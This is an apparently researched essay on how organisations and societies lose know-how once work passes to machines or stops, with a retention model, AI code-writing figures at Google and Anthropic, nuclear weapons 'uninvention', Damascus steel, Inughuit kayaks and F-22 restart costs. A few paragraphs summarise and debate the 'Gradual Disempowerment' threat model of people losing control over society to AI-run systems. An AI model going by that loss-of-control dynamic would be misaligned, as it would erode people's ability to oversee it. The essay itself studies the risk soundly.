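A simple calculation shows how long a skill can seem safe. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real company. Suppose six people are holders of a skill, meaning that they can do the work now without retraining. Each leaves independently at a constant rate of 15 per cent a year, and the company trains nobody new. The chance that a particular holder is still there after t years is e^(−0.15t), so the chance that at least one of the six remains is

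1 − (1 − e^(−0.15t))^6

If the work needs five such skills, each with its own six holders, the company must still have at least one holder of every skill. The chance of that is the single-skill result above raised to the fifth power.

| Years | Average number of holders left per skill | Chance that one skill survives | Chance that all five survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 78% | 29% |
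| 15 | 0.6 | 49% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.1% |

The chance that all five skills survive falls below half after a little more than eight years, when each skill still has an 87 per cent chance of surviving. After ten years, a manager who checks any one skill will probably find somebody who has it, but the odds are more than two to one that at least one of the five has been lost.

The outlook for a single year is even more reassuring. With six holders, the chance that all of them leave within a year is about 1 in 137,000. With three it is about 1 in 370, and with two about 1 in 52. It rises to 1 in 7 only when a single holder is left. A manager who asks every year whether the skill is likely to survive until the next review can therefore correctly answer yes through most of the decline.

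These results assume that the rate applies continuously, so about 14 per cent of holders leave each year. If exactly 15 per cent left each year, the ten-year figures would be 73 and 21 per cent. The results also assume that people leave independently, which they don't. An early-retirement offer could take several holders of the same skill at once, and if all six always left together, the skill's chance of surviving ten years would drop from 78 to 22 per cent.

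The model also counts people who haven't done the job for years as full holders, although the forgetting formula suggests that their experience would have faded. On the other hand, it treats everyone who leaves as gone for good, when a company can often call a retired employee. It also leaves out training, which is a major omission because keeping an average of six holders would require training about nine new people per skill every ten years.

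### Why nobody notices

While the replacement works, output is good. Costs usually fall and quality may improve, and these are what managers measure. When the last person with the old skill retires, no batch fails and no customer complains, because the company was no longer using it.

A gradual hand-off can look reversible because nobody tests whether the company can still do the work. A factory that makes something every week finds out within a week if it no longer can, but a company that has handed the work over may find out only when the contractor goes bankrupt or the machine breaks down, when there is little time to train people.

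Managers may not get a reliable answer if they ask staff whether they could take the work back. The people best able to answer may already have left. Someone who last did the job five years ago will answer from memory, and both the job and the person may have changed since. Newer colleagues who have only supervised the machine may not know what the work involved. Even the head of the Finnish accounting office had misjudged her staff.

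People don't necessarily overestimate what they can do unaided, though. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If so, the staff underestimated what they could do unaided. But most of them could presumably remember working without much help from AI, because Claude wrote very little of the company's code until early 2025. In ten years, fewer people will be able to make that comparison.

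### Writing software

Software companies are now handing coding over to AI in this way. AI generated 25 per cent of new code at Google in October 2024 and 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the share at 75 per cent in April 2026 and said that engineers approved the code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

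Both companies reported these figures themselves, and both sell AI coding tools. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an outside organisation, doubted reports in 2025 that AI was already writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

Even if the figures are right, they don't measure what engineers could still do without AI, or even show that engineers write less code than they used to. Google's engineers went from writing 75 per cent of new code to 25 per cent, but if the total had tripled in that time, they would be writing as much as before. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of this, the engineer would still be writing 1.6 times as much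 as before, but only 0.8 times as much if Claude wrote 90 per cent.

This comparison is rough because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with a share for the whole company. Anthropic also says that engineers now mostly direct and review the work, and that one employee had written no code for about five months, which suggests less practice. The average amount of practice can look adequate even when some people have stopped writing code altogether.

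Anthropic predicts that once Claude's code is as good as a person's, people will stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff think the quality is already about equal, though not all agree. Claude also does part of the reviewing now, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. The company estimated that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, which is a good reason to use it. Each step makes sense by itself, and at each one the company still employs people who used to do the work.

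Reviewing code provides some practice, but it is hard to say whether it is enough. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants who used AI fell furthest behind at finding errors, which reviewers have to do, but they were learning a new tool rather than keeping up an old skill.

Some of Anthropic's signs of progress are also signs that its engineers are getting less practice. They correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, even on the hardest tasks. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude, which found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. If Claude were unavailable, engineers would have to trace such obscure faults themselves. The company uses another copy of Claude to measure how often Claude succeeds.

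One anonymous employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". An engineer can be as good at programming as ever and still not understand a system that AI has built, because nobody ever had that knowledge. If a company withdrew the AI, its programmers might have to study their own product before they could work on it. They would at least have the code to study, which is much more than Y-12's staff had when they restarted Fogbank.

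Google may stop publishing the share of its code written by AI. In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage had lost its relevance and that the company now tracks productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*. Those measures are more useful for running the business, but they describe the combined output of engineers and AI, so both could keep improving while the engineers' own ability declined.

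### Programmers at other companies

A company that wanted to write its own code again might be able to hire people who had never stopped, because the reported share of code written by AI is much lower outside the leading AI companies. Fortune cites a figure of about 30 per cent at Microsoft in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 per cent of the Python functions it examined from the United States on GitHub, a code-sharing site. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by Sonar, a software company, estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

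So plenty of programmers were probably still in practice in 2025. But the lower figures may only mean that other companies started later. Google was between 25 and 50 per cent when Microsoft reported 30. Meta was aiming for about Google's level by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). If the rest of the industry follows, each company will have fewer practised programmers of its own and, at the same time, fewer to hire. EconoTimes notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

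### From one company to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think the same pattern could play out across society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small changes, as people and institutions each followed their own incentives. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by machines to take over.

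In their account, these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can neglect people. A government funded by income tax needs productive citizens, whereas one funded by oil revenue can ignore them. If AI did most of the work, taxes from AI companies could fund a government in the same way.

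Competition would drive the change. A company that kept people closely involved in every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. One part of society could not easily correct another, because companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people might eventually lose the ability to change course, and that in the worst case humanity could die out.

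This claim is more about power than skill, since workers who had forgotten nothing would still lose influence if nobody needed to employ them. But one mechanism in the paper, "anticipatory disinvestment", applies directly to the loss of know-how. If people expect a machine to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to teach it. The number of people who will later have the skill can then fall before any work is handed over, and a manager who checks only during hand-offs would miss the decline.

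The paper also describes how growth could hide the problem, since people might become richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrank. Similarly, a company's output can look good while its staff lose the ability to produce it without help.

Kulveit and colleagues also published a version in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report an experiment. They draw on history and economic theory and do not measure how much influence people have already lost. They propose ways to measure it, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and leave open how to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing them.

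### Replies to Kulveit and colleagues

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply posted online as rough notes, accepts that these pressures exist but doubts that they would disempower everyone. People who own capital would still receive income from it after wages had disappeared, and could have AI invest it for them. The few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. On this view, a small group is much more likely to end up with most of the power, unless the AI systems have aims that conflict with human interests.

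Another argument in the reply is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, because they will understand it much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. The objection is reasonable if the early stages are visible. The accounting firm gives some support to both sides, since it noticed its problem late but still recovered. Help from AI is harder to count on here, because a company that needs the AI to tell it whether it could manage without the AI does not have an independent answer.

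A further objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is more competent than people and serves their interests. Likewise, losing the ability to do something by hand does little harm if the machine does it better and is always available. The loss matters if the machine may fail, someone may withdraw it, or people may have reason to stop trusting it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the pressures that reinforce the trend, not those that would slow it. People organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also points out that money already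 spent, established routines and the need to coordinate with others can lock in a choice. A hand-off could therefore become hard to reverse while all the experts were still at work.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries matters more for know-how. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and he expects them to adopt AI at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that held back would lose wealth and power. But that country could still help with a restart as long as it had people who still did the work and were free to teach it, as Electric Boat's designers were during the Astute programme.

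## Can know-how be lost for good, or does it only become expensive to recover?

People who badly want a lost process back can usually recover something that does the same job, but they may not be able to copy the original. Copying is possible if a teacher, a working example or a sufficient set of instructions survives. Otherwise they have to work out parts of the process again, which can take as long as it did the first time. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi call such a loss "uninvention". They applied the word to nuclear weapons, which many people think can never be uninvented.

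### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

The physics behind nuclear weapons is in libraries worldwide and would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which disappears if they die without training successors. A government that wanted the weapons back after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, would have to reinvent them even if it still had the drawings. The weapons would have been uninvented in this "important (though qualified) sense".

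A version of the article became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The article's first evidence is the making of the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the whole laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had understood the physics fairly well but had badly underestimated the engineering. This shows that the first bomb was hard to make, but not that the second would be hard for someone with complete records of the first.

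MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even programs of up to a million lines of code left out important physics. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive power counted as "pretty good". New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

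Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress the kind of judgement that people could learn only through testing. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to defend the programs.

Their remaining evidence comes from the countries that built a bomb after the United States.

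| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? | Close contact with an earlier team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Apparently not | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Apparently not | No |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. The leader of the Soviet design team later said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

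Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. But they had seen only parts of the work, and none of them knew, for example, how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. The British changed the design twice and never managed an exact copy.

These histories show that good documents did not make the work easy. They are much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the British had by far the most contact with an earlier team and still took longer than the Soviet Union. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Stalin gave the bomb top priority, while the British team had to compete with other government departments for skilled staff.

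Two other facts count against a strong version of their argument. As far as they could tell, every country's first test succeeded, so the newcomers could learn what they needed without a teacher. Three of the four countries that went on to build a hydrogen bomb after the United States also did so faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three further reasons for caution. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible. People could learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work. And nobody can rule out an easier route to a crude weapon, since nearly all the known programmes aimed for something more advanced.

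### The view from Los Alamos

Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos replied in 2007 that people in many specialities had always shared the knowledge, not just a small group of designers, and that maintaining old weapons was creating new skills as the old ones faded.

Other accounts of the laboratory support both points. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), based on research among the staff, describes how a single test brought together physicists, engineers, materials experts, machinists and technicians. Newcomers learned by taking part, and experienced staff confirmed their own understanding. This stopped in 1992, when the United States suspended nuclear testing and cancelled its orders for new weapons. The laboratories now study their weapons through computer simulations, smaller experiments and old test data. According to Nautilus, this requires a more detailed grasp of the physics than testing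 did, and Los Alamos has called testing a "shortcut".

Sims's first point does not make the knowledge safe, because a laboratory needs all of those specialities at once to make a weapon.

The difficulty with his second point is that nobody can be sure the new skills are good enough without setting off a bomb. The United States had some experience of this when it suspended testing for about three years from 1958. Staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their calculations more as time passed, especially once some of the senior designers had left. When testing resumed, the results showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Today's computer programs are far better, but people are also likely to trust them more.

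A country could keep its nuclear weapons but lose the people who could tell whether they still worked, a danger MacKenzie and Spinardi called "accidental uninvention". In 1993, 22 current and retired staff met to discuss the future of Los Alamos. One of them thought the "scary part" was that there would always be people willing to certify weapons they had not tested.

To prevent this, the government funds a programme to maintain the weapons without testing. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and now costs more than $8 billion, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

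### When forgetting is the aim

Supporters of nuclear disarmament could find the loss of this knowledge useful. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a country that gave up its weapons would find it harder to rearm if it also let the people, equipment and organisations behind them disperse.

He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country has stopped making something but still has everything it needs to start again. In strong decline, the equipment has gone, the experienced people have left and the organisations no longer work together, so putting them back together is very hard.

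Ritchie's best example is nuclear testing, because the American government tried to preserve the ability to test and apparently failed. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call. But a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet that deadline. The test teams had broken up and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The study quoted a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

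Nobody has tried to restart nuclear testing, so the time it would take can only be predicted. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months if the government waived some of the usual rules, a fully instrumented test 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability 60 months. If these estimates are roughly right, the ability to test has become slow and expensive to recover but is not lost for good. They also suggest that a country restarting its tests could set off a bomb long before it could learn much from one.

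Ritchie accepts that no method of disarmament can guarantee that a country will never rearm. A government that was determined enough, and did not care about the time or cost, could probably rearm, and keeping nuclear power stations or submarine reactors would give it an advantage. He therefore wants to make rearmament as difficult as possible.

A delay helps only if other countries are watching and prepared to act. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail.

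Ritchie calls his analysis speculative, because no established nuclear power has disarmed. His American examples also show that a government can reverse a decline once it decides to pay. According to Time, the Biden administration gave Los Alamos $4.6 billion in one year, 130 per cent more than the laboratory had received five years earlier, as the United States resumed making nuclear weapons after three decades.

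### The kayaks of the Polar Inuit

A much smaller society lost several important skills and regained them only when outsiders taught them. The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in the far north-west of Greenland. When European explorers reached them in the late 1810s, they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or fishing spears, according to *Introducing the North Water*. Their ancestors had used kayaks to hunt in open water.

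In the early 1860s, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, joined the Inughuit. *Living in an oasis* recounts that their leader, Qillarsuaq, had committed two killings and fled north. About 16 migrants arrived when the Inughuit numbered only a hundred or so. One of the migrants later told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon. He said the country had many reindeer and salmon, but the Inughuit had not known how to hunt reindeer with a bow or make salmon spears.

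The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich used this case in 2011 to argue that people depend on techniques that no individual could work out alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a paper on the evolution of culture, summarises the underlying theory that people of ordinary intelligence who learn from one another over many generations can develop better techniques than any single genius could invent. If the people who know a technique die before passing it on, even clever descendants may be unable to replace it.

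It is less clear how the Inughuit lost their skills. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* places the loss well before the nineteenth century, after the climate had cooled and the population had become small and isolated. The kayaks were already gone by the 1820s, when the epidemic that popular accounts often blame killed many of the older people. The Inughuit stopped making kayaks and other things that required wood, so they may have given up the kayak for lack of materials and forgotten how to build it only later.

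A lack of materials cannot easily explain why the kayak stayed lost, though. European ships, a possible source of wood, began visiting in 1818, yet the kayak returned only when people who could build one arrived. The evidence for what these migrants taught is one man's recollection about forty years later, and he had good reason to be proud of his group's contribution. The timing still fits a loss of know-how, and the case resembles that of the TEA laser, which laboratories learned to build from people who had already built one.

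Henrich had made a related claim about Tasmania in 2004. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago, and he argued that its people then lost some of their more complicated tools because their population was too small. Learners usually copy an expert imperfectly, so a small population is less likely to include someone who matches or improves on the previous generation's best work.

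Critics dispute both the archaeology and the mathematical model. They doubt that the Tasmanians ever had all the tools they supposedly lost, and point out that people may abandon a tool because they no longer need it. For example, Tasmanians might have stopped fishing because other food was easier to get. The Inughuit are better evidence of harmful loss, because they resumed the old techniques as soon as someone could teach them.

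### Damascus steel

Smiths in the Middle East used small ingots of Indian steel to make Damascus steel swords, which were famous for the wavy pattern on their blades. The craft had died out by the nineteenth century, and nobody was left to teach it.

In 1998 the metallurgist John Verhoeven, the bladesmith Alfred Pendray and William Dauksch proposed that the pattern on Damascus steel blades depended on traces of elements such as vanadium in the ore from certain parts of India. As a smith repeatedly heated and hammered the steel, these impurities caused hard particles to line up in bands, forming the visible pattern. If merchants began to supply ingots made from a different ore, a smith could do exactly what his father had done and get a plain blade, with no way to find out why. After a generation of failures, there might have been nobody left who knew the forging method either.

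Other metallurgists, including Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, have put more weight on how smiths heated and forged the steel, which would make this mainly a loss of skill. There are also economic explanations, since guns reduced the demand for fine swords and the Indian steel industry declined. Several of these explanations could be true at once, because a smith already short of customers would have had little reason to spend years investigating bad ingots.

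Pendray and Verhoeven made new blades that closely resembled the old ones, which is good evidence that their method can produce the pattern. It doesn't show that a change of ore ended the craft, because finding a method that works cannot explain why people stopped using an earlier one.

### What makes a second attempt easier?

People trying to recover a process benefit from knowing that it once worked. The Soviet government put only modest effort into an atomic bomb until the American bombs of 1945 proved that one was possible, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Soviet scientists also knew which approaches had succeeded, so they could concentrate on plutonium and leave uranium until later. But this confidence can mislead. NNSA dropped its substitute for Fogbank partly because it had made the original before.

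A surviving sample gives people something to measure and a standard to meet. Metallurgists could test museum blades for vanadium, which the original smiths could not have detected. But a sample doesn't show how it was made.

Better instruments can even help people understand a process better than their predecessors did, as happened with the second version of Fogbank. Modern machines can also do work that once took rare skill. But Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon shows the limits of buying equipment. Iraq began in the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software from abroad, yet it still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a lack of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed an important reactor in 1981.

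A substitute may make recovering the old process unnecessary. The Inughuit relearned how to use the bow in the 1860s, but they later got rifles through trade. People have far fewer options when they must reproduce a particular material exactly than when they only need something that serves the same function.

A second attempt can also be harder than the first because, apart from the lost suppliers and new safety rules that held up other restarts, the people doing the work may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. For example, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how people soak and toast bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, for a long time to make it safe. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, but nobody can taste them. Someone trying to reconstruct the recipe might leave out a tedious step, notice nothing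 wrong with the meal and conclude that the step was unnecessary.

### Copying, reinvention and failure

People can nearly copy a lost process if they can get the same materials and someone elsewhere still does the work and is willing to teach it. The Inughuit therefore regained in a few years what they had lacked for generations. The Soviet bomb team could not do the same with good documents alone.

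Without a teacher, people have to reinvent at least part of the process. They have a good chance of succeeding if they have money, time and a quick, reliable way to tell whether each attempt has worked, but they may end up with a different method from the original without knowing it. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, but MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that nobody can be sure they work the stone as ancient people did. The uncertainty does not matter if the tool cuts well, but it matters much more for a part in a nuclear warhead, where a small difference might stop the weapon from working and the laboratory cannot test the whole weapon to find out.

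A recovery can fail because an essential material no longer exists, or because nobody can recognise a good result. A very small group may also lack the people and resources to keep trying after repeated failures. But many processes probably stay lost because nobody wants them enough to pay for an attempt, and in those cases nobody can know whether it would have succeeded.

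## How can the ability to go back be kept, and when is it worth the cost?

An organisation can prepare for a restart by keeping records, tools or people, or by continuing to do a little of the work. Records and tools are cheap to keep but rarely enough. People who still do the work are a much better safeguard, but somebody has to pay them every year for a restart that may never happen. Some of these methods have reasonable cost estimates, but hardly anyone has tested how well they work.

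### Archives and recorded interviews

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have tried harder than most organisations to record what their experts know. According to Physics Today, all three were already videotaping many of their activities by 1994, when Sandia National Laboratories became the first to start formal interviews on a large scale.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes the Knowledge Preservation Project after about two years. The staff had recorded 350 hours of video interviews with about 50 engineers and had a list of 150 more people to interview. A moderator usually interviewed each expert with one or two colleagues, in two-hour sessions totalling up to 20 hours. They discussed what had failed and why, and ideas that engineers had dropped because the technology of the time was not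 good enough. Including colleagues was sensible because experts often don't realise what they need to explain, and someone who knows the work can ask.

The project leader admitted that with video "you often don't know what you have on tape", so Sandia linked a transcript to each recording. Typing a keyword brought up the moment when somebody said it.

Thirty years later, Los Alamos is working on the same problem with better tools. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports in its magazine that its staff have made more than 100 recordings in eight years. They have also built an AI tool called Terrier, which answers questions by finding the relevant documents among more than two million. The project's manager calculated that indexing the laboratory's eight decades of documents by hand would take about 2,000 years.

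Interviews can recover relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain if somebody asked. They are much less useful for skills of the hand and eye. Gibson (2023), in *You can't download a brain*, quotes Trinity Overmyer, who leads the recording team, on what a machinist knows after 40 years, such as how a part smells when it is right and how the sparks look. Overmyer thinks people need hands-on work to learn this. Her view of the limits of her team's videos is more credible because she has good reason to promote them.

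There is little evidence of how much the recordings help. The laboratory estimates that one package of organised material saves each new member of a warhead team 55 hours of searching. That is about a week and a half of work, but a physicist says weapons designers there take 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. The laboratory's advanced course for designers lasts three years and takes up to 20 hours a week. The Rocky Flats archive has been more useful, because it made a planned set of experiments unnecessary, but former employees had to remember that the records existed.

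Experts should record what they know while the work is still under way. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, told Los Alamos National Laboratory that scientists had been too busy during the testing years to preserve what they knew. The knowledge passed "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". The team designing the new W93 warhead is writing down its decisions and its reasons as it goes.

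If an organisation stores samples of the finished product and every ingredient, a later team can at least measure how its own materials differ. Samples would help more than interviews when the process depended on something the experts never noticed, because the experts couldn't describe it.

### Storing the F-22's tools

The F-22 fighter is unusually well documented because the US Air Force asked RAND to price several ways of ending production and later made its own estimate of the cost of a restart.

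*Retaining F-22A Tooling* (RAND, 2011) compared storing all the government's special tools with storing only those needed to maintain existing aircraft. Storing them all cost only $17 million more up front and about $150,000 more a year. The extra tools had originally cost $194 million, so storing them was worthwhile if the chance of needing them again was more than about 9 per cent, ignoring the small annual charge and the cost of getting old tools working.

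A restart would need more than tools, though. In the earlier *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), RAND warned that leaving the tools in place under covers "provides the appearance of maintaining a production capability" but preserves neither the skilled workforce nor the knowledge of how to build the aircraft. RAND therefore included the cost of keeping 50 to 150 people on the programme during a two-year gap. Keeping 100 people, the middle estimate, would have cost $65 million, or roughly $325,000 per person per year including overheads. The contractors would still have had to rehire about 2,000 others.

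Those 100 people would have cost about $0.9 million per aircraft, spread over the 75 aircraft in RAND's plan. Saving that much on each restarted aircraft would have covered their cost, which seems likely for an aircraft costing well over $100 million. But if the chance of a restart was only one in ten, they would have had to save nearly $9 million per aircraft. RAND did not estimate how much they would save, and people who look after a stopped line get little practice at making anything.

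### What a warm line would have cost

A warm line preserves more, because people, suppliers and machines all keep working. For the F-22, RAND considered building five aircraft a year for three years before returning to 20 a year. The table compares this with continuing at 20 a year, with stopping for two years and then restarting, and with stopping for good. Each option except stopping for good produces 75 more aircraft. All amounts are in 2008 dollars.

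| Option | One-off costs of stopping and restarting | Cost to build each aircraft | Average cost per aircraft, including everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 20 a year | $79 million | $139 million | $173 million | $13.0 billion |
| Warm line | $111 million | $154 million | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
| Stop for two years, then restart | $513 million | $179 million | $227 million | $17.0 billion |
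| Stop for good | $79 million | – | – | $0.4 billion |

The warm line would have saved only about 6 per cent compared with stopping and restarting, and only if the Air Force went on to buy all 75 aircraft. By the end of the three slow years, it would have bought 15 aircraft, costing about $3.2 billion at the option's average price and probably more, since slow production is inefficient. That is an expensive way to keep a skill unless the customer wants the aircraft anyway.

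Most of the extra cost of a restart would have come after the line reopened. Each aircraft would have cost $40 million more to build than if production had continued, which adds up to $3.0 billion for all 75. One-off costs would have risen by only $0.4 billion. Part of the $3.0 billion comes from lost experience and part from the low rate of output at which a restarted line would have begun. The warm line shows that a low rate is expensive even when production never stops.

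These figures are rougher than they look in the table. RAND based many of the one-off costs on judgement, and the Air Force later said there were many more tools than RAND had assumed. The main contractors also refused to let RAND survey their suppliers. The contractors' own estimate was that about a fifth of the suppliers had an even chance of some problem that could make them unavailable after two years. RAND suggested buying parts from the riskiest suppliers in advance, but this would have needed special permission from Congress.

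### What a restart would have cost later

The Air Force stopped F-22 production at 187 aircraft and stored the main production tools. In 2016 Congress made it study a restart. According to The War Zone's *Here's the F-22 Production Restart Study the USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018), the Air Force estimated the start-up cost for 194 more aircraft at $9.9 billion in 2016 dollars.

| Start-up item | Estimated cost |
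|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.77 billion |
| Additional government costs | $1.50 billion |
| Approving suppliers and materials again | $1.22 billion |
| Other restart costs | $1.16 billion |
| Refurbishing the tools | $0.23 billion |

Each aircraft would then have cost between $206 million and $216 million, and the whole programme about $50.3 billion. About 95 per cent of the tools were still available, but refurbishing them was only 2 per cent of the start-up cost. Redesign was the largest item, because nobody made the engine or the radar any more. The factories were also gone or in use for other aircraft, including the newer F-35.

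In 2011 RAND had estimated the one-off cost of a restart between 2013 and 2016 at only $307 million. The two estimates are not directly comparable because the Air Force planned a larger order and included the redesign and the government's own costs. Still, keeping the tools and a few experts does not keep a radar in production.

The Air Force also had a reason to make a restart look expensive. The report repeatedly warned that new F-22s would compete with the F-35 for money, and did not consider whether the F-35's suppliers could reduce the cost of a restart. The War Zone found the start-up cost suspiciously high and thought the Air Force had probably decided on its conclusion in advance. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson said there were no plans for a restart, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

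### Scheduled practice

When a machine has taken over the work but the experts are still employed, an organisation can ask them to do it by hand occasionally. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged, but did not require, airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable.

The evidence that such practice works is weaker than one might expect. Casner and colleagues found no significant benefit from it in a small simulator study. The pilots struggled most to navigate and to recognise failures, and they get little practice at either by turning off the autopilot on a clear day while the computer still plans the route.

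The Polish colonoscopy study is also discouraging, because the doctors' detection rate fell even though they still worked without AI far more often than most organisations would schedule. If the doctors had become less attentive, more days without AI might not help unless someone also checked how carefully they were looking.

A practice session should cover judgement as well as routine, without the machine's prompts, and somebody should compare the results with an earlier standard. For example, an accountant could work out a client's depreciation from the tax rules before seeing the software's answer. This takes some working time but produces a record of whether the skill is being maintained.

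### Rebuilding on a schedule

An organisation that makes something only rarely can remake it at fixed intervals, whether or not the old one has worn out. The best-known example is the Ise shrine in Japan, where carpenters put up new wooden buildings beside the old ones every 20 years and then take the old ones down. A carpenter who first helps at 25 can take a senior role at 45 and advise at 65. The rebuilding also gives regular work to the suppliers of timber, thatch and ritual objects. The old buildings stay up until the new ones are finished, so the carpenters can copy them directly.

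The long tradition of rebuilding Japan's Ise shrine every 20 years does not quite prove that the method works. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but it later resumed. Carpenters had presumably kept building other things, and people may have kept some records, so the 20-year cycle may explain less of the tradition's survival than its admirers think. It is also hard to know how closely today's shrine resembles the earliest ones after so many copies.

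Weapons laboratories have gone much longer between new designs. The W93 is the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years, so some designers may have spent most of their careers without working on one. Rebuilding is affordable at Ise because people want the new shrine. If a factory made unwanted goods every few years just to stay in practice, nearly the whole cost would go toward preserving the ability to make them.

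### Could an AI system teach the work back?

If an AI system has taken over the work, it might be able to teach people to do it again. Unlike a retired expert, it could answer questions at any hour and give thousands of learners individual help. But nobody seems to have tested this by letting people lose a skill while an AI does the work, having the AI retrain them, and then checking whether they can work without it.

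The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Shen and Tamkin's small experiment with programmers suggests that an AI assistant can support learning or replace it, depending on whether people ask it to explain the work or do it. But the programmers were learning something new rather than recovering an old skill.

Terrier can already help teach weapons work, but only by finding what people wrote down and showing it to someone who needs it. If no document mentions an impurity or the right way to hold a tool, the search will not find it.

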